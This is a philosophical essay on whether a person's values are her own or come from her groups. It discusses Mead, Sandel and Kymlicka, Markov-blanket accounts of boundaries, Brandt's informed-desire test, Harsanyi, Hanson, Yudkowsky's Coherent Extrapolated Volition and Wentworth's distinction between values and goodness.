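In *Mind, Self, and Society* (1934), the American philosopher George Herbert Mead held that a child acquires a self by adopting other people's attitudes towards her. When she plays at being a mother or a policeman, she takes one role at a time. In a game like baseball, she has to know what all the other players expect of her, so she learns to see herself from the standpoint of the whole team, which Mead called the "generalised other". He called the attitudes she adopts the "me", and her response to them the "I". Even the child can't fully predict this response, so Mead's self is social without being a copy of the group.

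Charles Taylor, in *Sources of the Self* (1989), argued that people know who they are only if they know where they stand on questions about what is good and worth doing. He thought they can ask such questions only in a language they learn by talking with others, so nobody can be a self alone. Michael Sandel, in *Liberalism and the Limits of Justice* (1982), criticised John Rawls for picturing a self that exists before its aims and then chooses them. Sandel argued that people discover some of their attachments, such as those to a family or a nation, and that these partly make them who they are. In his view, a person without such attachments would lack character rather than be perfectly free.

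Will Kymlicka replied, in *Liberalism, Community and Culture* (1989), that the daughter can ask whether she really has a duty to her father even if that duty is part of who she is. She doesn't have to imagine herself without any attachments to do so. She can question the duty while relying on her beliefs about fairness between siblings, and later question those beliefs while relying on others. She can't question everything at once, because she would have nothing left to judge by. But a liberal needs to claim only that she can question any one attachment, and Sandel's argument doesn't refute that.

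Sandel and Kymlicka disagree less than they seem to, since Sandel accepts that people can reflect on their attachments and change their understanding of who they are. Kymlicka seems right that a value can be part of someone and still be open to question, but it is less clear that everyone is able to question their values. In a closed sect, each belief may support all the others, so a member who doubts one still has the rest as reasons to believe it.

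### A mathematical boundary around a living thing

Some researchers hope to find the limits of a mind with mathematics. They use the Markov blanket, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced in 1988 for networks of variables. A blanket is the smallest set of variables that makes the inside independent of the outside once we know the state of the blanket:

P(inside | blanket, outside) = P(inside | blanket).

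Bruineberg, Dołęga and colleagues (2022), in *The Emperor’s New Markov Blankets*, illustrate this with a burglar alarm. John, a neighbour, phones the owner when he hears the alarm, but he has tinnitus and sometimes phones when the alarm is silent. Once we know whether the alarm rang and the state of his tinnitus, learning that there was a burglar doesn't change the probability that he will phone. The alarm and the tinnitus are therefore the blanket around his call. If the arrows in a network stand for causes, a variable's blanket contains its direct causes, its direct effects and any other direct causes of those effects.

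In *How to determine the boundaries of the mind*, Kirchhoff and Kiverstein use such blankets to try to settle the dispute over the extended mind. They conclude that the mind has boundaries within boundaries, some of which include things in the person's environment.

Andrew Critch applies a similar idea to living systems, mainly with AI safety in mind. *«Boundaries», Part 1* describes a boundary as a kind of membrane that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, and distinguishes it from a social norm. *«Boundaries», Part 3a* calls the inside of the system its "viscera". The boundary has a passive part, which the environment mainly controls, and an active part, which the viscera mainly control. In an animal, these are roughly its perceptions and its actions. The system must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

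Real boundaries leak, so Critch measures how much. Let *V*, *A*, *P* and *E* be the present states of the viscera, the active boundary, the passive boundary and the environment, and let *V′* and *A′* be the next states of the viscera and the active boundary. "Infiltration" is the conditional mutual information

I(*V′*, *A′*; *E* | *V*, *A*, *P*),

which is how much an observer could learn about the system's next state by looking at the environment, if she already knew everything about the system's present state.

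Suppose a surgeon tosses a coin and, if it lands heads, secretly alters a sleeping woman's brain so that she wants to join a sect. Nothing she perceives depends on the coin. An observer who sees how the coin landed learns one bit of information about what she will want next, so infiltration is one bit.

Suppose that a preacher tosses the coin and, if it lands heads, talks her into joining. Everything he does to her passes through her eyes and ears. An observer who already knows what she sees and hears at each moment learns nothing more from the coin, so infiltration is zero whether the preacher lies to her or gives her excellent reasons. A boundary of this kind can mark off an organism without marking off its values, because teaching and manipulation pass through the same layer.

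Critch distinguishes crossing a boundary from violating it. When two single-celled paramecia exchange DNA, each can open its boundary through its own way of making decisions, so neither violates the other. This distinction helps with cases of force. It helps less with manipulation, because a skilled manipulator gets his victim to open up by her own decision. It also helps less with small children, who have few standards of their own to decide by, which is also a problem for Christman's test.

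Bruineberg and colleagues have a more basic objection to using Markov blankets to find the limits of a mind. They compare blankets to the contour lines on a map, which are useful for reading the map but don't exist on the mountain. They call the blankets in a researcher's model "Pearl blankets", and what some researchers take to be real boundaries in the world "Friston blankets", after the neuroscientist Karl Friston. Inferring a real boundary from one in a model requires philosophical premises that the mathematics doesn't supply.

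In one of their examples, a doctor taps a patient below the knee with a hammer, and the leg jerks. The hammer and the patient's brain can both make the same neurons in the spine fire, so in a simple model the hammer belongs to the Markov blanket around the brain's command. Hardly anyone would call a doctor's hammer part of the patient's boundary. A researcher could remove it from the blanket by adding the tendon to the model, but then the boundary depends on how much detail she chooses to include.

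The same thing can happen with values. Suppose a model contains only the daughter's sense of duty, her brother's sense of duty, and whether their father has company on Saturday. Her brother's duty is in the blanket around hers, because both affect whether their father has company. If a researcher adds whether the daughter visits, as a step between her duty and her father's company, her brother's duty is no longer in the blanket, even though nothing in the family has changed.

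Seth, Korbak and Tschantz reply in *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) that there is a continuum between seeing a blanket as a useful tool and seeing it as a real boundary. *Redressing the Emperor in Causal Clothing* (2022) instead places the blanket "in the eye of the beholder", because anyone who wants to know what their actions caused must first form an idea of where they end and the world begins.

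Agreeing that a blanket is real would not settle the constitutive claim. Burge's patient has the same body in both communities, and the same signals cross his skin, but if Burge is right, he thinks different things in each. Researchers could also draw blankets around Otto alone, around Otto and his notebook, around a married couple or around a whole village. All of these could satisfy the equation, so satisfying it doesn't determine which one marks the limits of a person.

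## Proposals for deciding which influences to keep

The daughter who looks after her father can ask whether to keep the duty her village taught her without first settling where she ends and the village begins. Philosophers and economists have proposed several ways to answer such questions, many of which depend on what a person would want in better conditions than her own. Murphy (1999) calls these conditions a "hypothetical desire situation". Among philosophers who equate a good life with fulfilled desires, he reports a consensus that the desires that matter are those a person would have in that situation, not her actual ones.

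### Desires that survive the facts

In *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), the philosopher Richard Brandt proposed testing a person's desires by improving only her grasp of the facts. In this process, which he called "cognitive psychotherapy", she takes something she wants or dreads for its own sake and pictures the relevant facts vividly, repeatedly and at the right moments. As Sennett explains in *Brandt's Search for Rational Desires*, Brandt allowed no other influence on her. Nobody may reward or punish her, tell her what is good or shameful, or impress her with their authority, because that could let in other people's values. Brandt called a desire rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. He then proposed that moral philosophers replace "good" with "rationally desired".

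Suppose a man's parents always sneered at manual work, and he dreads becoming a carpenter. He repeatedly pictures what carpenters earn, how they spend their days and how many of them enjoy the work. If the dread fades, it was irrational, and he can discard it as his parents' prejudice.

But the man's dread might not fade. Brandt accepted that people learn some desires so firmly in early childhood that no amount of information will shift them, and he counted these as rational. If the man's parents taught him their prejudice early enough, Brandt would have to count it as rational too. His method removes a group's shallow influences and keeps its deepest ones, which is nearly the opposite of what someone worried about indoctrination would want.

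Sennett objects that an alcoholic who still craves drink after losing his family and his job would also count as having a rational desire. He suggests a third category, "non-rational", for desires that facts neither weaken nor strengthen. This seems more accurate, but it might leave undecided whether to keep much of what groups teach. For example, the daughter could learn everything about old age and state homes and still feel just as bound to her father.

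The facts used in Brandt's test also come from a society. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, notes that the person must use the science of her own day and publicly accessible evidence. American psychiatrists officially classified homosexuality as a mental disorder until 1973, so a gay man who took the test in 1960 might have had to keep reminding himself that he was ill.

Brandt hoped the process would be free of values. *Brandt's Instrumentalism*, a book chapter on his theory, argues that it assumes reflection and self-scrutiny are better than spontaneity. The chapter doesn't object to that assumption, but contends that the process separates healthy desires from unhealthy ones, not rational ones from irrational ones. Even if the process does this perfectly, a man could lose every unhealthy dread and be left with only the healthy values his parents gave him.

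### Leaving out malice

The economist John Harsanyi also favored informed preferences over actual ones, a distinction he discusses in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods*. But he thought some preferences should not count, however well informed. In an essay in *Utilitarianism and beyond*, edited by Sen and Williams (1982), he argued that a society adding up what its members want should leave out preferences that come from sadism, envy, resentment or malice.

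Suppose a thousand people would each gain 1 unit of satisfaction from watching a bully humiliate a man, and the man would lose 500. If every preference counts, the humiliation produces a net gain of 500. Harsanyi's rule excludes hostile preferences, so only the victim's loss counts. He argued that utilitarianism rests on goodwill towards everyone, and that a person's hostile preferences therefore have no claim to be included.

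This rule sorts preferences by their content, so it can't tell us whether they are a person's own. A man may feel envy, for example, without anyone having taught him to. People also learn from their groups which feelings count as antisocial. In a village that expects families to avenge insults, people may see resentment as a form of loyalty.

Ng goes further and argues that social evaluation should ignore people's concern for others, whether kind or malicious, when it doesn't affect their own welfare. There is a good reason to exclude kindness as well as malice, because counting it would give a patient with forty loving friends a stronger claim to a hospital bed than a patient with none. But Ng's rule would be a very odd way to sort a person's values, since it would set aside most of the daughter's concern for her father, which may be more central to her than anything she wants for herself.

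### Individuals and teams

Malice also matters to the argument that we should look for values in individuals rather than in a group's rules. Many rules exist so that people who want different things can cooperate. For example, when one computer sends a request to open a connection over the internet, the other has to acknowledge it. An observer who studied only this rule would learn almost nothing about why people send each other messages. Legal and religious codes may similarly leave out most of what the people who live under them care about.

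What people say they want as a group can also have almost no content. If everyone claims to want "the common good", and the common good is the average of what everyone claims to want, the phrase refers mostly to itself. People also often hide their preferences under social pressure, so their public statements are a poor guide to what they want.

According to the argument, groups also have a reason for spite that individuals usually lack. Suppose 100 rivals have 100 coins each, and any of them can pay 1 coin to destroy 10 of someone else's. An attack costs the attacker 1 coin, but the damage averages only 0.1 coins per person. He falls behind everyone except his victim, and his share of all the coins drops from 1 per cent to 0.991 per cent.

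Suppose the same people are divided into two teams of 50. If one member pays a coin to destroy 10 of the other team's, his team leads by 4,999 coins to 4,990. If all 50 members attack, the totals are 4,950 and 4,500, and each attacker's share of all the coins rises to 1.05 per cent. A member who lets the other 49 attack ends up with slightly more, 1.06 per cent. A team that wants to win therefore has reason to teach its members to hate the other side, or to punish those who hold back.

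However, the calculation depends on the number of rivals, not on whether they are teams. If an attacker has a share *s* of all the coins and pays *c* to destroy *d*, his share rises when

*s* > *c*/(*c* + *d*).

If the spiteful person loses 1 and the victim loses 10, that means any share above one eleventh. Two brothers dividing an inheritance both have shares well above that, so each has a reason for spite even without a team.

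Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* describes experiments, including the "Joy of Destruction" game, in which people were willing to make others worse off at a cost to themselves. In a two-player game, the motive could equally be a wish to come out ahead or malice. Anyone who infers values from individuals will therefore find some that Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

The argument for reading values from individuals leaves room for at least some important values to be collective. A more basic limit is that this approach doesn't separate a person from her surroundings. It avoids mistaking a traffic rule for a deep commitment, but many of the daughter's values came from her village.

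### Keeping every accident, or only success

In *Which Of Your Origins Are You?*, the economist Robin Hanson asks which of these influences a person should accept. He observes that most people absorb the values of their culture and mix them with their own temperament and experience. The resulting values guide them well enough in the situations they are likely to meet, but give little guidance about very different worlds, such as a distant future. To extend her values that far, a person has to find a pattern in her past choices and feelings, and dismiss whatever doesn't fit as error.

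Suppose a man gives money to a beggar on nine days and walks past on the tenth, when he is hungry and late. He could embrace every accident that shaped his choices, in which case he values giving to beggars except when hungry and late. Or he could see himself as a product of natural selection, among ideas as well as genes, and keep only the influences that help his descendants to last. He would then give up charity if it didn't help them. Most people would rather keep the charity and disregard the tenth day, but Hanson can find no principle that justifies keeping one and not the other. Since embracing every accident seems hard to accept, he is tempted to say that his core aim is to win at natural selection, though he sees why that might feel awkward.

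One reader commented on the post that values don't need this kind of justification. A person can admit that her values are an accident of biology, time and place, and still apply them to the far future. She is no more inconsistent than someone who knows why he likes cake and still eats it. This seems right, so discovering where a value came from doesn't oblige anyone to give it up. But it only partly answers Hanson, because the man with the beggars still has to decide whether walking past was a value or a lapse. He can use his other values to decide, for instance by asking whether he is ashamed of it. This test relies on endorsement again and has the same regress, though people ordinarily settle such questions this way.

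Another reader asked Hanson to compare two futures. In one, his descendants become mouse-like animals with little intelligence, which friendly aliens carry all over the galaxy and never allow to die out. In the other, his descendants stay intelligent but remain few and confined to Earth. The mouse-like descendants are far more successful, but the reader expected Hanson to prefer the intelligent ones. If he does, he cares what kind of descendants he has, and may also care whether they are honest or kind.

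Hanson rejected the policy of embracing every accident because it was hard to accept, but a galaxy of mice is hard to accept too. Having relied on intuition in the first case, he can't ignore it in the second by dismissing this preference as one more accident to discard. Even someone who wants only to win has to choose what counts as winning, since a celibate monk whose teachings reach a whole continent has spread his ideas but not his genes. And the lack of a sharp line doesn't force anyone to an extreme, just as there are still children and adults even though no particular day turns one into the other.

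*Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*, a proposal for what goals to give AI systems, takes a position between Hanson's extremes. It proposes keeping the moral intuitions that evolution gave humans, such as a liking for fairness, and using evolutionary theory to identify when people are likely to go wrong, especially in conditions unlike those they evolved in. But the paper acknowledges that these intuitions only partly rank the possible outcomes, so many different sets of preferences fit them. For example, the intuitions could fit both a village where daughters care for their fathers and a country where the state provides that care. Evolution therefore leaves undecided much of what groups add.

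### What people would want if they had grown up together

Another proposal leaves the choice of which influences to keep to an improved version of humanity. In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed that a very powerful AI should pursue whatever humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wished to be and "had grown up farther together".

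Yudkowsky illustrates this with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he wrongly thinks the diamond is in it. Giving him box A wouldn't really help him. Fred also wants to kill a man named Steve and claims to have good reasons, but his motive is hatred. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he would be horrified by his plan if he hated Steve less. Yudkowsky concludes that Fred's extrapolated wishes don't include the murder.

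Yudkowsky deliberately includes the influence of other people in this method. He says the AI should not work out what each person would become if she made her decisions alone in a padded cell. People always deal with other people, and he thinks social life helps to make them nicer. JoJo, the dictator's son, might never have become a torturer if he had grown up among the families of his victims. The method would thus remove some effects of the groups people were born into, while adding the influence of a society that has never existed.

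That added influence could be large. If humanity worked like the sharing village in the conformist model, growing up together would make everyone a sharer or everyone a keeper, depending on which side of the tipping point people started. An AI looking for agreement would find it either way, but growing up together would have created that agreement.

Yudkowsky's proposal offers some protection against this. He wants the AI to hold back where people's future wishes are unpredictable, but that doesn't help here because the model's outcomes are entirely predictable. He also lets the AI leave out some social forces, such as the competition to make the most appealing trashy television, and wants people's own wishes to decide what it takes into account. This is more helpful, because people might well ask it to leave out conformism. But to find out whether they would, the AI must first predict what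 they would think, and it has to either include conformism in that prediction or leave it out. Yudkowsky acknowledges that programmers have to choose a starting point, and that different reasonable starting points might lead to different results.

Another problem is how far ahead the AI should look. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* compares a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve an abstract puzzle about patterns on a grid. If the hunter-gatherer learned enough, he might come to want what the scientist wants, but his present self would hardly recognise that wish as his own. Yudkowsky proposed trusting such remote selves more when they warn against something than when they recommend it, though later in the same document he treated this rule as only a possible addition. The caution seems sensible, because a future self who can foresee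 a disaster is useful even to someone who doesn't share her tastes.

### What appeals to people and what they call good

Wentworth (2025) argues in *Human Values ≠ Goodness* that people can find their values by noticing what they yearn for when they imagine it. His own examples include a night of dancing and a mathematical theory of minds. He distinguishes these values from "goodness", the messages people spread about what others should value. Parents and teachers told him not to steal, to tidy up and to respect his elders. Some of these rules help people trust each other, but others seem designed to make children easier to manage.

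Wentworth recommends keeping the parts of Goodness that help satisfy people's values in the long run and dropping the rest. He doesn't recommend ignoring Goodness entirely, and describes a man called Albert who ignores it and may end up friendless, broke or in prison.

Steven Byrnes replied in the comments that the essay overlooks norms that people have made their own. He gives the example of a 12-year-old girl. When her parents tell her to be kind, she rolls her eyes; their advice is Goodness. The way she arranges her pillows, which she has never mentioned to anyone, is her own taste. But her enthusiasm for crop tops with baggy trousers is both deeply felt and copied from older girls.

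Wentworth answered that the clothes are among her values if they excite her in themselves, but if she really wants people to like her, then being liked is the value. This is a good answer, much like Postlewaite's distinction between deep and reduced-form preferences. But if it is right, a group can give a person real values, so looking for a feeling of yearning won't separate what is hers from what came from other people.

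Another commenter found the underlying mistake, which is that the essay identifies values by how they feel and Goodness by where it comes from. This is like dividing computers into laptops and those that run Unix, when many are both. A further comment compared yearning to something the brain learns from praise, imitation and stories. If that is right, Albert has ignored some rules and also cut himself off from much of what would have shaped his later desires.

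Some values come with no yearning. One commenter firmly believes in helping sick friends but finds the thought of driving over with their groceries annoying. Other yearnings seem wrong to follow. When someone asked Wentworth about a sadist whose society taught him not to torture animals, he replied that the man might hold back to keep his friends. He added that if nearly all humans enjoyed torturing animals, then by their own values they should do it. He thinks people resist this conclusion because they want their own values to be universal. Harsanyi would have excluded the sadist's pleasure on grounds of goodwill, but Wentworth's method can provide those grounds only for people who already feel goodwill.

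The most useful objection compares a heroin addict with a gay man in a society that condemns them both. Wentworth's distinction treats them alike, because each yearns for something his neighbours call bad and may hate himself for it. The commenter who raised the case thinks the addict is right about what he wants to want and the gay man is mistaken. Most people today would agree, but a gay man in 1960 might have wished to change as sincerely as any addict.

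Bowles's test could help here if we apply it to the wish to change rather than the yearning. Suppose both men move to a city where nobody minds what they do. The gay man's wish to be different may well fade, because it depended on other people's contempt. The addict has more reason to keep wishing he could stop, since heroin can still ruin his health there.
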